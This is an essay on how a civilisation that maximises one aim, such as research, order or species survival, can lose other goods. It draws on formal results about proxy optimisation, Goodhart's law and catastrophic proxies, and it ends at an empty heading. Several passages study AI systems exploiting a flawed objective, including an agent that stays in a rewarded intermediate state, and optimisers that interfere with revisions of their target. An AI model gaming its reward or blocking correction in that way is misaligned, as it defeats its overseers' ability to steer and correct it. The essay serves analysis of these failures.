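# Why maximising a single principle such as science, state control or species survival can produce bad long-run futures

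## What it means to maximise one principle over the long run

A civilisation can organise itself around a single principle, ranking all its options by one aim such as knowledge, public order or the survival of the species. It could carry out such a plan completely and still lose most of what makes a future good. Explaining how that could happen draws on ethics, which asks what has value and whether it is one thing or several, and on political history, since some governments have had one overriding aim. It also draws on the study of humanity's long-run future, a small field in which philosophers, cosmologists and risk analysts think about periods of thousands to trillions of years.

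Three imagined civilisations illustrate what maximising one principle could mean. The first devotes all its resources to research. It trains every child for the laboratory, closes the theatres because they produce no findings, and over a few million years settles questions in physics and mathematics that nobody alive today could state. The second puts order above everything else. It has had no war or riot for a hundred thousand years, and to keep the peace it records every conversation, assigns people their work, and punishes new ideas because they unsettle the public. The third does whatever most improves its species' chance of survival. It scatters sealed colonies across many star systems, keeps them on rations, forbids travel between them for fear of disease, and breeds its people for hardiness.

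Each of these civilisations succeeds by its own standard. An official in any of them could check the records and find nothing wrong.

### Four attitudes to a principle

Almost everyone cares about knowledge, order and survival, so an objection to the three sketches should be to the kind of commitment they involve, not to caring about these things. Suppose a society cares about knowledge and has 100 units of labour a year, 20 of which it needs to keep its people alive and working (the numbers are invented). It could take any of four attitudes to knowledge.

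| Attitude | What the society does | Labour spent on research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuing it | Weighs research against music, leisure, care of the old and so on | Perhaps 25, more or less as circumstances change |
| Giving it priority | Funds research first, up to a set level, then divides the rest | 50, then no more |
| Treating it as a limit | Refuses ever to falsify a result or burn a library, and otherwise decides on other grounds | Any amount, possibly very little |
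| Maximising it | Chooses whatever yields the most knowledge | 80, and some of the other 20 if people can work on less |

To maximise something, in this sense, is to treat no amount of it as enough and to accept no independent limit on the means of pursuing it. A society's target is whatever it in fact maximises, which may differ from what is valuable.

Giving one aim priority becomes maximising it once the society sets no limit on how far to pursue it. If research always comes first and there is always more research to do, the other aims only decide between options that serve research equally well. A society that learns as much as it can but never experiments on unwilling people is not a maximiser in the sense used here, because it limits its means by a rule that does not come from the aim of learning.

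People who talk in maximising language often hold one of the milder attitudes. The effective altruism movement's usual slogan, for example, is to use evidence and reason to do the most good possible. Yet Michael Nielsen observes in his notes on the movement that many members back away from the maximising part, so the view comes in stronger and weaker forms. The same is surely true of people who say that science or security comes first. The case against single-principle futures is a case against maximising only, so it mostly doesn't apply to a scientist who loves knowledge or a government that makes safety a high priority.

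### Three ways a single aim can fail

A civilisation that maximises one target can go wrong by pursuing the wrong value, by neglecting other values that matter, or by using a poor measure of the right value. People often confuse these problems, which need different solutions.

Order, for example, may matter only because people need it to live well. It would then have instrumental value, the worth a thing has because it helps bring about something else. A civilisation with perfect order in which nobody lives well would have produced a great deal of something with no worth of its own, and measuring order more accurately would not fix this.

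Knowledge seems different because many people think that understanding the universe is valuable for its own sake. If they are right, the research civilisation did gain something valuable. Its mistake was to treat friendship, beauty and freedom as worth having only when they helped research.

A measure of species survival can go wrong because someone has to decide what counts as survival. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out that our descendants will probably become a different species over long periods through genetic drift alone. They therefore count as human any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one led by beings that humans or their descendants engineer. A government that guarded the present human genome would be using a narrower proxy for survival, and might fight changes that its own citizens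 would happily accept as humanity continuing. A government that accepted any line of machines descended from human engineering might make the opposite mistake and count as survival what most people would consider extinction.

Which complaint applies depends in part on whether value monism or value pluralism is correct. Value monism is the view that all value reduces to one basic kind, such as pleasure. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and don't reduce to one another. A monist who believes only in pleasure and a pluralist can agree that the research civilisation went badly wrong, but the monist will say that it pursued the wrong thing and the pluralist that it pursued only one of many right things. They will disagree about a civilisation that maximises pleasure itself and measures it perfectly, because the only remaining complaint is that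 pleasure is one value among several, which the monist denies. The argument against maximising is therefore weakest against a monist who has picked the correct value, and anyone who wants to apply it to that case has to argue for pluralism first.

### Trajectories, and what goes on the vertical axis

Baum and colleagues define the long-term trajectory of human civilisation as the path it takes through the entire future period in which it could continue to exist. They sort the possibilities into four broad classes:

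- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is now;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it serious harm, up to and including extinction;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course;
- astronomical trajectories, in which it expands beyond Earth.

The classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space. The paper argues that, over the long term, civilisation will probably die out or transform rather than maintain the status quo. In any case, the warming Sun should make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. This is a particular problem for the order civilisation, because a regime that suppresses all change to stay stable would eventually have to permit some very large changes or die out on Earth.

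Knowing which of the four classes a future belongs to doesn't tell us whether it is good. Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their curves unlabelled because what belongs there depends partly on ethics. Some theories add up quality of life across the whole population, others take the average, and others focus mainly on the people who are worst off. Some value nature or animal welfare for its own sake, others only as a help to civilisation. On a view that gives most weight to suffering, a growing population could even be bad. The same history could therefore appear as a rising line under one theory and a falling line under another. A civilisation that maximises a single principle in effect uses that principle as its vertical axis, so it sees its line rise even if it would fall by another measure.

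Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, prefers the term "technological development" to "progress" because it is not true by definition that growing capabilities make things better. He also proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, that if scientific and technological effort never effectively stops, civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture may be false, but if it is roughly right, very different civilisations would end up with similar powers, and much of the difference between a good future and a bad one would lie in what they used those powers for.

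The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, fills in the axis directly. He plots v(t), the value of humanity at each moment, whatever the correct theory says value consists in. If humanity lasts for a time τ, and v̄ is the average of v(t) over that time, then the total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

In terms of the formula, the survival civilisation tries to increase τ and ignores v̄. If its policies double how long humanity lasts but cut the average value of each century to a third, the total falls to two thirds of what it would have been. If life under those policies is bad enough for v̄ to drop below zero, every extra century makes the total worse. But a policy that multiplies τ by a thousand can increase the total even if it greatly reduces v̄, which is why thoughtful people take survival-first thinking seriously.

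Ord's framework requires value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and each bit of value to belong to a particular time. Ord allows art, knowledge, achievement and the environment to count alongside wellbeing, so a pluralist can use the framework, but a pluralist who thinks these things share no common measure will object to putting them on a single axis. Ord also says that the framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, so principles that work as limits do not appear on the graph.

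### Good futures that compete for the same matter

The universe has a huge but finite amount of room for different aims. In his essay *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Anders Sandberg, who has been writing a book on what humanity could eventually achieve, writes that physics appears to allow a population of at least 10²⁹ people across the Milky Way and at least 10³⁸ across other galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe will carry remote galaxies out of reach if nobody tries to settle them within about 100 billion years.

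Sandberg then lists eight kinds of really good future:

- survival, in which humanity lasts as long as it can in some form;
- modest futures, with idyllic lives, close relationships and perhaps near-perfect justice, and nothing very strange;
- gardening, in which people maintain Earth's biosphere and perhaps spread life elsewhere;
- happiness, in the form of extreme and possibly widespread bliss;
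- abolishing suffering, for humans or for every being that suffers;
- posthumanity, in which people deliberately turn themselves into something better or more diverse;
- deep thought, meaning science, philosophy and culture far beyond present understanding;
- creativity, in which people remake parts of the world for its own sake.

Sandberg describes these as "not mutually exclusive", and a civilisation could value and have some of each. They conflict when somebody tries to maximise one. Sandberg imagines happiness-maximisers racing to convert as much matter as possible into hedonium, matter arranged to produce nothing but pleasure. Maximisers of deep thought might instead drag galaxies together into permanent clusters filled with computers. The same galaxy could not be used for both. Gardeners may want giant engineering works to shield a biosphere from a brightening sun, and no settlement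 of space at all. Some conflicts have nothing to do with quantity. A gardener who spreads wild nature to other planets also spreads whatever suffering wild animals undergo, which somebody trying to abolish suffering would have to count as a loss.

Sandberg suggests that moral trades could ease the competition. People who want to stay at home could keep Earth as an idyll while expansionists take the rest. Groups with short horizons could have the universe while the stars still shine, and patient groups could have the cold era trillions of years later. Expansionists would give up little by leaving Earth alone, since it is a tiny share of the available matter. But a maximiser has a reason to accept such a trade only while it lacks the power to take everything. Earth's atoms would make a little more hedonium, and a principle with no ceiling or outside limit gives no reason to spare them.

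### What scenarios can and cannot show

The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) contains six stories set in the year 3000, none of which describes a civilisation ruled by a single aim from beginning to end. The stories are based on a 1999–2000 study in which this international futures-research network asked a selected panel about nineteen long-range factors. In the story that comes closest, humanity searches the sky for other minds for nine centuries, finds none, and, fearing that it is alone, commits itself to a "Noah project" to leave the solar system before the Sun dies. Even in that story, the characters want to save more than the species, because if they stay, Aristotle, Beethoven and Emily Dickinson will vanish along with everybody else.

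Two other stories, contributed by individual panellists, come close to maximising a single principle in different ways. In Forrest Bishop's story, humanity's descendants treat preserving and extending superintelligent consciousness as their great imperative. They fill a sphere 400 light-years in radius and restore Earth's old continents mostly on a whim. Allen Tough describes a galactic union devoted to knowledge, which admits only civilisations that can add to it. The union also requires them to scrap their weapons and live in harmony with their home biosphere, so it limits how they may pursue knowledge. Total control appears only in the panel's comments, where respondents list it among the low-probability consequences of nanotechnology. By contrast, in "The Great Divides", three kinds of being (unmodified humans, people merged with technology, and artificial life) pursue different ways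 of life in an uneasy peace.

The Millennium Project's *2050 Global Normative Scenarios* lists fifteen norms that participants in the same network said a desirable future should embody. Environmental sustainability ranked first, plenty second, preservation of the human species ninth and security last. This poll of people who like thinking about the future doesn't establish what is valuable, but it suggests that people rarely describe a future with a single aim when asked what they want.

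A scenario can show that an outcome is coherent. Nothing in the idea of perfect order, for example, rules out a society that has perfect order and very little else. One coherent case is enough to refute the claim that success at some aim guarantees a good future. A scenario can also list what is missing from the world it describes, though how bad the loss is depends on one's theory of value. However, coherence is fairly easy to achieve on paper, and the three civilisations at the start might turn out to be unworkable for reasons that a short sketch conceals. Bostrom separates scenarios that people offer for their symbolic significance from those they offer as literally plausible, and sketches like these belong with the symbolic ones until somebody supplies a mechanism.

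These stories cannot show how likely such futures are. Bishop's opens with a worldwide currency collapse in 2000–2001, and Tough's with a confirmed alien radio signal on 18 February 2007. Neither event happened, so both thousand-year histories were wrong within their first decade. The Millennium Project says it does not claim to describe what will actually happen. Its panel rated the plausibility of the separate factors, but nobody rated the finished stories. Among the factors, a generally accepted global system of ethics scored 2.93 on a five-point scale, where 3 means "reasonably plausible".

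Planners who work over much shorter periods have the same difficulty. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, describes exploratory energy scenarios as sets of plausible pathways that are not claimed to be the most probable. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, report that schools of scenario planning have divided over whether to use plausibility or probability. Silberzahn (2023), in *The Limitations of Scenarios in an Uncertain World*, argues that supposedly bold scenarios tend to stay rooted in their creators' identity and mental models. A commenter on *60+ Possible Futures*, an online list mostly about advanced AI, says that its entries are stereotypes of a sort and that a hybrid is more likely than any pure case. Sandberg likewise expects real civilisations to have mixed motives.

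Silberzahn goes further, arguing that prediction under real uncertainty is impossible, which seems too strong. Bostrom answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that predictability comes in degrees. He counts ruling out even one scenario as a form of prediction, along with conditional forecasts of the form "if x is done, y will result". The case against maximising a single principle mainly needs conditional forecasts about what a society would give up if it maximised order or knowledge, and whether it could later reverse that choice. The past provides evidence on those questions. Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, reviews methods for looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead and recommends that such studies look as far back as they look forward.

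## How goods outside the target are given up

Suppose a society divides 100 units of labour and materials a year among research (r), freedom (f) and welfare (w), so that r + f + w = 100. The numbers are again invented. The units for freedom support things such as independent courts, elections and time that nobody else controls. The units for welfare provide food, medicine and rest.

If the society maximises research and cares about nothing else, it chooses (100, 0, 0), with every unit going to research. Under any other split, it could get more research by moving a unit from freedom or welfare, so it keeps moving units until none are left, even if nobody dislikes freedom.

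That split could not last, because starving people do no research. A more sensible target would be knowledge, K, which depends on the condition of the researchers as well as on laboratory budgets:

K = r^0.7 × w^0.3

An extra unit of research spending raises knowledge, K, by a proportion of about 0.7/r, and an extra unit of welfare spending raises it by about 0.3/w, where r and w are the amounts already spent on each. Whenever one of these gains is larger, the society can increase K by moving spending towards it. K is therefore highest when the two gains are equal and nothing is spent on freedom. The society spends 70 units on research, 30 on welfare and none on freedom, which gives a K of about 54.3.

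The society now spends 30 units on welfare without valuing it any more than before. The figure comes from the exponent 0.3, which describes how much research depends on researchers' health and energy. If a drug let people work without rest, and the exponents changed to 0.95 for research and 0.05 for welfare, the society would cut welfare from 30 units to 5 even though its aim had not changed.

| Target | Research | Freedom | Welfare |
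| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| r^0.7 × w^0.3 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| r^0.95 × w^0.05 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| r^0.6 × f^0.1 × w^0.3 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The bottom row assumes that freedom helps research, as it may well do. Scientists who can speak freely find each other's errors, so the society has a reason to support that freedom. It has no such reason to let people choose their religion or leave the laboratory for good, so it spends the 10 units only on the kinds of freedom that raise K.

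In the (70, 0, 30) society, moving one unit from research to freedom would reduce knowledge by about 1%. A society that gave knowledge priority without maximising it might accept that loss, but a maximiser won't, because the added freedom brings no knowledge in return.

### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the (100, 0, 0) result. They are writing about designers who give an AI system an incomplete list of what they want, but nothing in the mathematics requires the optimiser to be a machine. Their model has these parts:

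- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of what is available.
- True utility, U(s), depends on all L attributes and rises with each of them.
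- The target depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It rises with each of those and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser changes the world gradually, always through possible states, until the target is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the process settled on a state in which some omitted attribute, say freedom, was above its minimum. Since C strictly increases in freedom, lowering freedom slightly would release some resources, which the optimiser could spend on a small increase in an attribute that the target includes. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the target. So the old state did not have the highest score, and the process could not have settled there.

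An optimiser that maximises only research would give up an enormous amount of freedom for a tiny gain in research, however much people value freedom. Adding more goods to the target doesn't help much, because an optimiser whose target includes 99 out of 100 goods still reduces the hundredth to its minimum.

The minimum for a good outside the target can be above zero. A government that cannot read minds cannot reduce freedom of thought below a certain level, however little it values that freedom. But that level depends on technology, which can change over thousands of years.

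### Goods that help the target

In the (70, 0, 30) split, a society that wants only knowledge keeps a good deal of welfare. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the example breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

To apply the model, describe each state by its knowledge, freedom and welfare. A society with welfare w needs research spending of K^(10/7) × w^(−3/7) to produce K units of knowledge, so the resource constraint is

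C = K^(10/7) × w^(−3/7) + f + w − 100 ≤ 0

Extra welfare now has two effects on C. It uses resources directly, but it also reduces the research needed for each unit of knowledge. Suppose the society wants K = 50. With 10 units of welfare it needs 99.7 units of research, and the total of 109.7 exceeds the resource limit. With 20 units of welfare it needs only 74.0 units of research, and the total of 94.0 is within the limit. More welfare has reduced the total resources needed for the same knowledge, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of any attribute always uses up resources.

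The theorem therefore doesn't cover welfare here, and its conclusion would be false for welfare. The proof still works for freedom, because freedom only adds to the cost. One could instead describe each state by what the society spends on research, freedom and welfare. The constraint would then fit the theorem, but welfare would be part of the target's formula and no longer count as omitted.

On either description, a maximiser gives up an outside good until giving up more would hurt the target. If the good does nothing for the target, the maximiser cuts it to the minimum. Most things people care about are useful for something, so a competent single-aim society would throw away less than Theorem 1 alone implies.

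But the society keeps 30 units of welfare only because it knows the formula for K. Without that knowledge, a society can give up a useful good by mistake if the benefits arrive slowly or come from something nobody measures. Schmer-Galunder (2026) recounts in *Culture in the Code* that German foresters who planted for timber alone got more of it for generations before the loss of undergrowth damaged the soil and the trees.

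### When the trade does harm

Driving a good to its minimum is not always bad. If a unit of research were worth as much as a unit of freedom or welfare, however much of each the society already had, then (100, 0, 0) would be as good as any other split. How bad each split is depends on one's theory of value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome of Theorem 1 may not be suboptimal.

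A website that recommends content illustrates the harmful case. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the target because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can drop below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

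The early gains occur because the site starts with plenty of diversity and little revenue, so trading some diversity for revenue is worthwhile. Each further unit of revenue uses more of the limited resources than the last. Eventually the trade does more harm than good, but the system keeps making it.

Theorem 2 gives a general condition for this kind of failure. The condition is that, for any level of utility, however low, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. When the condition holds, maximising any incomplete target will push true utility down to any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness tends to hold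 when increasing each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, the true value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of about 6.64. A society that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total value of about 4.25.

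If the society began at (3, 3), worth 6, it has lost a lot. If it began at (2, 2), worth 4, it is slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so compactness alone doesn't establish that people will end up worse off. In the second case, the society avoided a net loss because beauty had reached its minimum and could not fall further.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit on how bad things can get. With such a function, maximising happiness can still take society to the same corner and away from the best state. Neth also describes a world in which leaving something out is harmless. If each unit of y takes the same resources as a unit of x but is worth twice as much, a society that maximises y and ignores x will reach the best possible state.

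Theorem 1 still holds despite Neth's criticisms, but anyone who predicts that an incomplete target will lead to a bad future has to say where the society starts, how low the omitted goods can fall and whether gains in the target are worth the loss of those goods. Freedom and welfare can probably fall very low, since history contains many cases of slavery and famine.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the harm. The first is to make the optimiser leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that gains on a suitable target are real gains. The second is to let people change the target at regular intervals, so that they can direct the optimiser towards whatever they currently value most for the resources it takes. This produces steady improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. Combining the two methods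 leads to the best possible state.

Revising the target works only if the optimiser doesn't interfere with the revisions. A society devoted to order may interfere a great deal, since people who propose a different aim cause disorder.

### Targets that leave nothing out but measure badly

A society can also choose a target meant to stand for everything it cares about and find that the target measures those things poorly. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a value once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

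| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The measure contains some error, so choosing the highest score also favours options with a large error in their favour | The policy that did best in trials was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The measure tracked the value under ordinary conditions, but maximising it leads to unfamiliar ones | Order and happiness both rise as a country leaves civil war, then order keeps rising under total surveillance |
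| Causal | The measure and the value had a common cause, so raising the measure directly does nothing for the value | A ministry fills libraries with books nobody reads because learned countries have large libraries |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own learn how to produce high scores | Managers meet a production quota with shoddy goods |

The regressional variant is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 policies whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Officials see only a score for each policy, which is its true value plus an independent error that follows the same bell curve, and they choose the policy with the highest score. That score averages about 4.6, but half of it is error, so the chosen policy's true value averages only about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the best of the 1,000.

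The officials will be disappointed, but they have still done much better than by choosing at random. If they search through a million policies instead, the winner's true value rises to about 3.4, so more optimisation has helped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, notes more generally that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that harder optimisation doesn't always make matters worse.

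The extremal variant matters more for the long run. All the evidence on how order relates to living well comes from a few thousand years of fairly similar societies. In that range, more order has often been better, especially for people who had very little of it. A civilisation that pursues order for a hundred thousand years will leave that range early on, and the old correlation will then be almost no evidence about the effects of more order.

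*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* makes the broader claim that when a complex system pursues a goal by optimising an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. The claim covers central government, markets, evolution and AI. This pressure can meet resistance, so the claim is compatible with cases like the 1,000 policies.

A small error that treats a means as an end can also have large effects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an intermediate state that helps it reach a final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the target also mistakenly gives some reward for being in the intermediate state. The agent can stay there indefinitely and collect an average of M/20 per step. If it goes on to the final goal, it gets M once and then spends a very long time in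 an ordinary state with little reward. If that time lasted 100 steps and brought no reward, the average would be about M/100, so the agent stays in the intermediate state.

People could easily make the same mistake about order or survival, treating a condition for a good life as the goal. A government that did so could keep securing that condition forever and never turn to the things that make life good.

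### One wrong score

An error in a target doesn't have to be large or common to be dangerous. The loss from choosing by score has a simple upper limit, which follows from a theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020):

loss ≤ (true value of the best option − highest score of any option) + largest overrating of any option

This formula uses the largest overrating rather than the average error. A measure could be right about a million options and still lead to a terrible choice because it overrates one. Someone who picks the highest-scoring option is also likely to pick that one, because overrating raises its score.

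*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a target would have to be to rule out the worst outcomes. In the paper, f(x) is the true value of a state x, and g(x) is its value according to the target. An optimiser with power k starts from a probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards states where g is high. With k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is at or near its highest value.

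The target g is η-catastrophic for f if, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser does the work, the expected true value ends up no higher than η:

lim sup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞

If η is the lowest value that f can take, Cross and colleagues simply call the target catastrophic. The definition is demanding because it must hold for every possible optimiser. If a good state and a terrible state tie for the highest score, the target is not catastrophic, because some optimiser would choose the good state.

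Their simplest model has a finite set X of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Researchers test the target and accept it if it disagrees with the true values on no more than a proportion β of states. Two theorems describe when a catastrophic target could pass:

- If true values vary and no state has a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic target can pass whenever β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states (Theorem 4.1).
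- If n states are perfect and the true values include at least three different numbers, a catastrophic target can pass whenever β is at least (n + 1)/|X| (Theorem 4.2).

If no state is perfect, one wrong score is enough to make an optimiser choose the worst state. The target can give that state a score of 1 and score every other state correctly, so only a test that demands perfect agreement would exclude the target. If some states are perfect, the target must also underrate all of them, because an optimiser might otherwise choose one. People who would be content with many different worlds are therefore safer than people with a single ideal.

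Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Both trains should go straight. Turning slows a train, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | True value | Value according to the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The target is correct for three of the four states, but a powerful optimiser using it will still crash the trains. The loss is 0.9, which equals the limit given by the formula above (0.9 − 1.0 + 1.0). A junction with 20 two-way switches would have 1,048,576 states, and a target could be correct for more than 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

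In a model with continuous states, Cross and colleagues find that no statistical test of this kind is strict enough to rule out catastrophic targets. However small the permitted error, a target can closely match the true values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. They admit that such a target isn't particularly natural. Their theorems show that catastrophic targets exist, but don't show how often anybody would end up with one.

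### Counting everything at the wrong rate

Neth describes three ways a target can be too simple. It can omit some features, in which case he calls it a subset proxy. It can include every feature but combine them too crudely, for example by adding happiness and beauty together when one is worth more than the other. Or it can measure something different that people believe is correlated with what they value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model deals directly only with subset proxies.

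This matters for single-principle societies because their defenders can usually broaden the principle. A defender of order can say that real order includes justice and contentment, and a defender of science can say that a knowledgeable society would consider art and friendship worth knowing about. If omission were the only problem, a broad enough principle would solve it.

Cross and colleagues respond with what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that people care about and differ from true value only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. The Pareto frontier is the set of possible states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that, if the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on that frontier has a true value of η or less.

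In the 100-unit society, the frontier consists of every split that uses all 100 units, including (100, 0, 0). The theorem implies that some target that counts research, freedom and welfare will still lead to (100, 0, 0). One such target is r + 0.5f + 0.5w. Moving a unit from freedom or welfare to research always gains half a point on this target, so the society puts all 100 units into research. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant that wants both more meals and happier customers, but could end up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

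Wrong weights can also be fairly harmless. Suppose the true value in Neth's world of happiness and beauty is 2x + y, but people maximise x + y. They end with 3.32 of each, for a true value of 9.97. The best possible is 10.21, so they lose about 2%. The loss is small because each extra unit of happiness takes more resources than the last, which stops the society from putting everything into one good. In the 100-unit society, the resources needed for each extra unit never rise, so a modest error in the weights leads people to put everything into one good.

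Cross and colleagues show that a broad target is not automatically safe, though their result is weaker than the one for omissions. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, maximising any target that leaves out a good drives that good to its minimum, whereas under those of Theorem 6.1, only some targets that include everything are bad. Maximising a tradeoff proxy also always leads to the frontier, so no resources are wasted. It could lead to the worst state only if the set of possible states had an unusual shape.

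Cross and colleagues don't deal with correlated proxies, but Neth notes that Theorem 1 can cover them. The proof requires the target to rise only with the features it includes, and one of the omitted features could be what people wanted. If a ministry maximises the number of books in libraries because that number is correlated with learning, learning is an omitted good, and it falls to its minimum unless it helps to increase the number of books.

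### How far the theorems apply to real societies

No government can optimise without limit. Cross and colleagues mention a simple kind of optimiser that makes high-scoring states exponentially more likely as its power k increases. Applied to the railway example, with all four states equally likely at the start, it produces these results:

| Power (k) | Expected true value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
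| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.006 |

A weak optimiser with a catastrophic target does about as well as chance. Only a strong one reliably crashes the trains.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems. It contrasts a robot that acts at random, and so falls over and lies on the floor, with a very capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. Under the conditions the paper sets out, catastrophe results from competence, and limiting capability to the right degree avoids it and even produces valuable results. The paper also notes that most known cases in which a system exploited a flaw in its objective were benign. If the argument carries over to governments, an aim that did some good when clerks pursued it with paper files could do great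 harm when officials with far greater powers pursue it. Cross and colleagues likewise favour systems that limit how hard they optimise, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from among the better-scoring options.

Societies also pursue their aims less consistently than the models assume. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, describe people and societies as complicated systems that usually make local improvements and then get stuck. The United States, for instance, still hasn't fully adopted the metric system because changing would be painful, whatever the eventual benefits. In their view, constraints such as existing technology, capital and social structures usually affect the outcome more than any optimisation within them. A society devoted to research would probably keep some of its theatres for centuries because closing them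 would be too much trouble.

This is a good reason to doubt that any government will reach (100, 0, 0) within a few decades. It is less reassuring over a million years, when technology and institutions can change many times. Neth remarks that Theorem 1 describes only where the process ends, not how fast it gets there. The endpoint is what matters for a long-run trajectory, but as far as the theorem shows, reaching it could take a thousand years or a billion.

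It is easier to defend the claim that a society maximising one aim will start to give up other goods than any claim about how far it will go. The proof of Theorem 1 considers one small exchange at a time, and the exchanges a society finds will affect it even if it misses others. An ordinary government with a single overriding aim will tend to cut whatever seems useless for that aim when it notices the savings. This may do some good for a while, as it did for the recommendation website, because the aim may be something people badly lacked.

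People setting a national aim are unlikely to accidentally give a high value to the worst possible state but not to the states near it. They are much more likely to leave goods out, because they choose simple aims and measure what is easy to measure. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is probably a better guide to single-principle societies than the more dramatic constructions of Cross and colleagues, at least for goods that don't help the target.

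Competition can also limit the damage. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things loses customers, and may close before it does much harm. A country that makes the same mistake can fall behind its neighbours and change course. A civilisation that had applied one principle everywhere would have no competitors to limit the damage in this way.

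## How much value is lost when one good is missing

In the 100-unit society, maximising research led to a split of (100, 0, 0) between research, freedom and welfare, or (70, 0, 30) once the researchers' health affected their results. Judging how bad those outcomes are requires a rule for combining the three goods into a single figure, and three simple rules give very different answers.

| Split (research, freedom, welfare) | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean |
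| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (100, 0, 0) | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| (70, 0, 30) | 100 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 17.3 | 33.3 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column.

Under the plain sum, value is additive: a unit is worth the same whichever good it goes to, so the (100, 0, 0) society, which gave up freedom and welfare, lost no value. Under the sum of square roots, value is concave in each good, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The hundredth unit of research adds about 0.05, while the first unit of freedom adds 1. The (100, 0, 0) society has 58% of the value of an equal split, and the (70, 0, 30) society has 80%. Under the geometric mean, value is multiplicative, and both societies have zero value because they have no freedom.

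In the (70, 0, 30) society, moving one unit from research to freedom reduces knowledge by about 1%. The move leaves the plain sum at 100 and raises the sum of square roots from 13.8 to 14.8, but it raises the geometric mean from 0 to 12.7, more than a third of the highest possible value. If goods multiply, a society that maximises knowledge gives up most of the value it could have had to avoid a very small loss of knowledge, whereas if they add, it gives up nothing. So people who agree that knowledge, freedom and welfare all matter can still disagree about how much harm comes from maximising one of them.

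### A future without boredom

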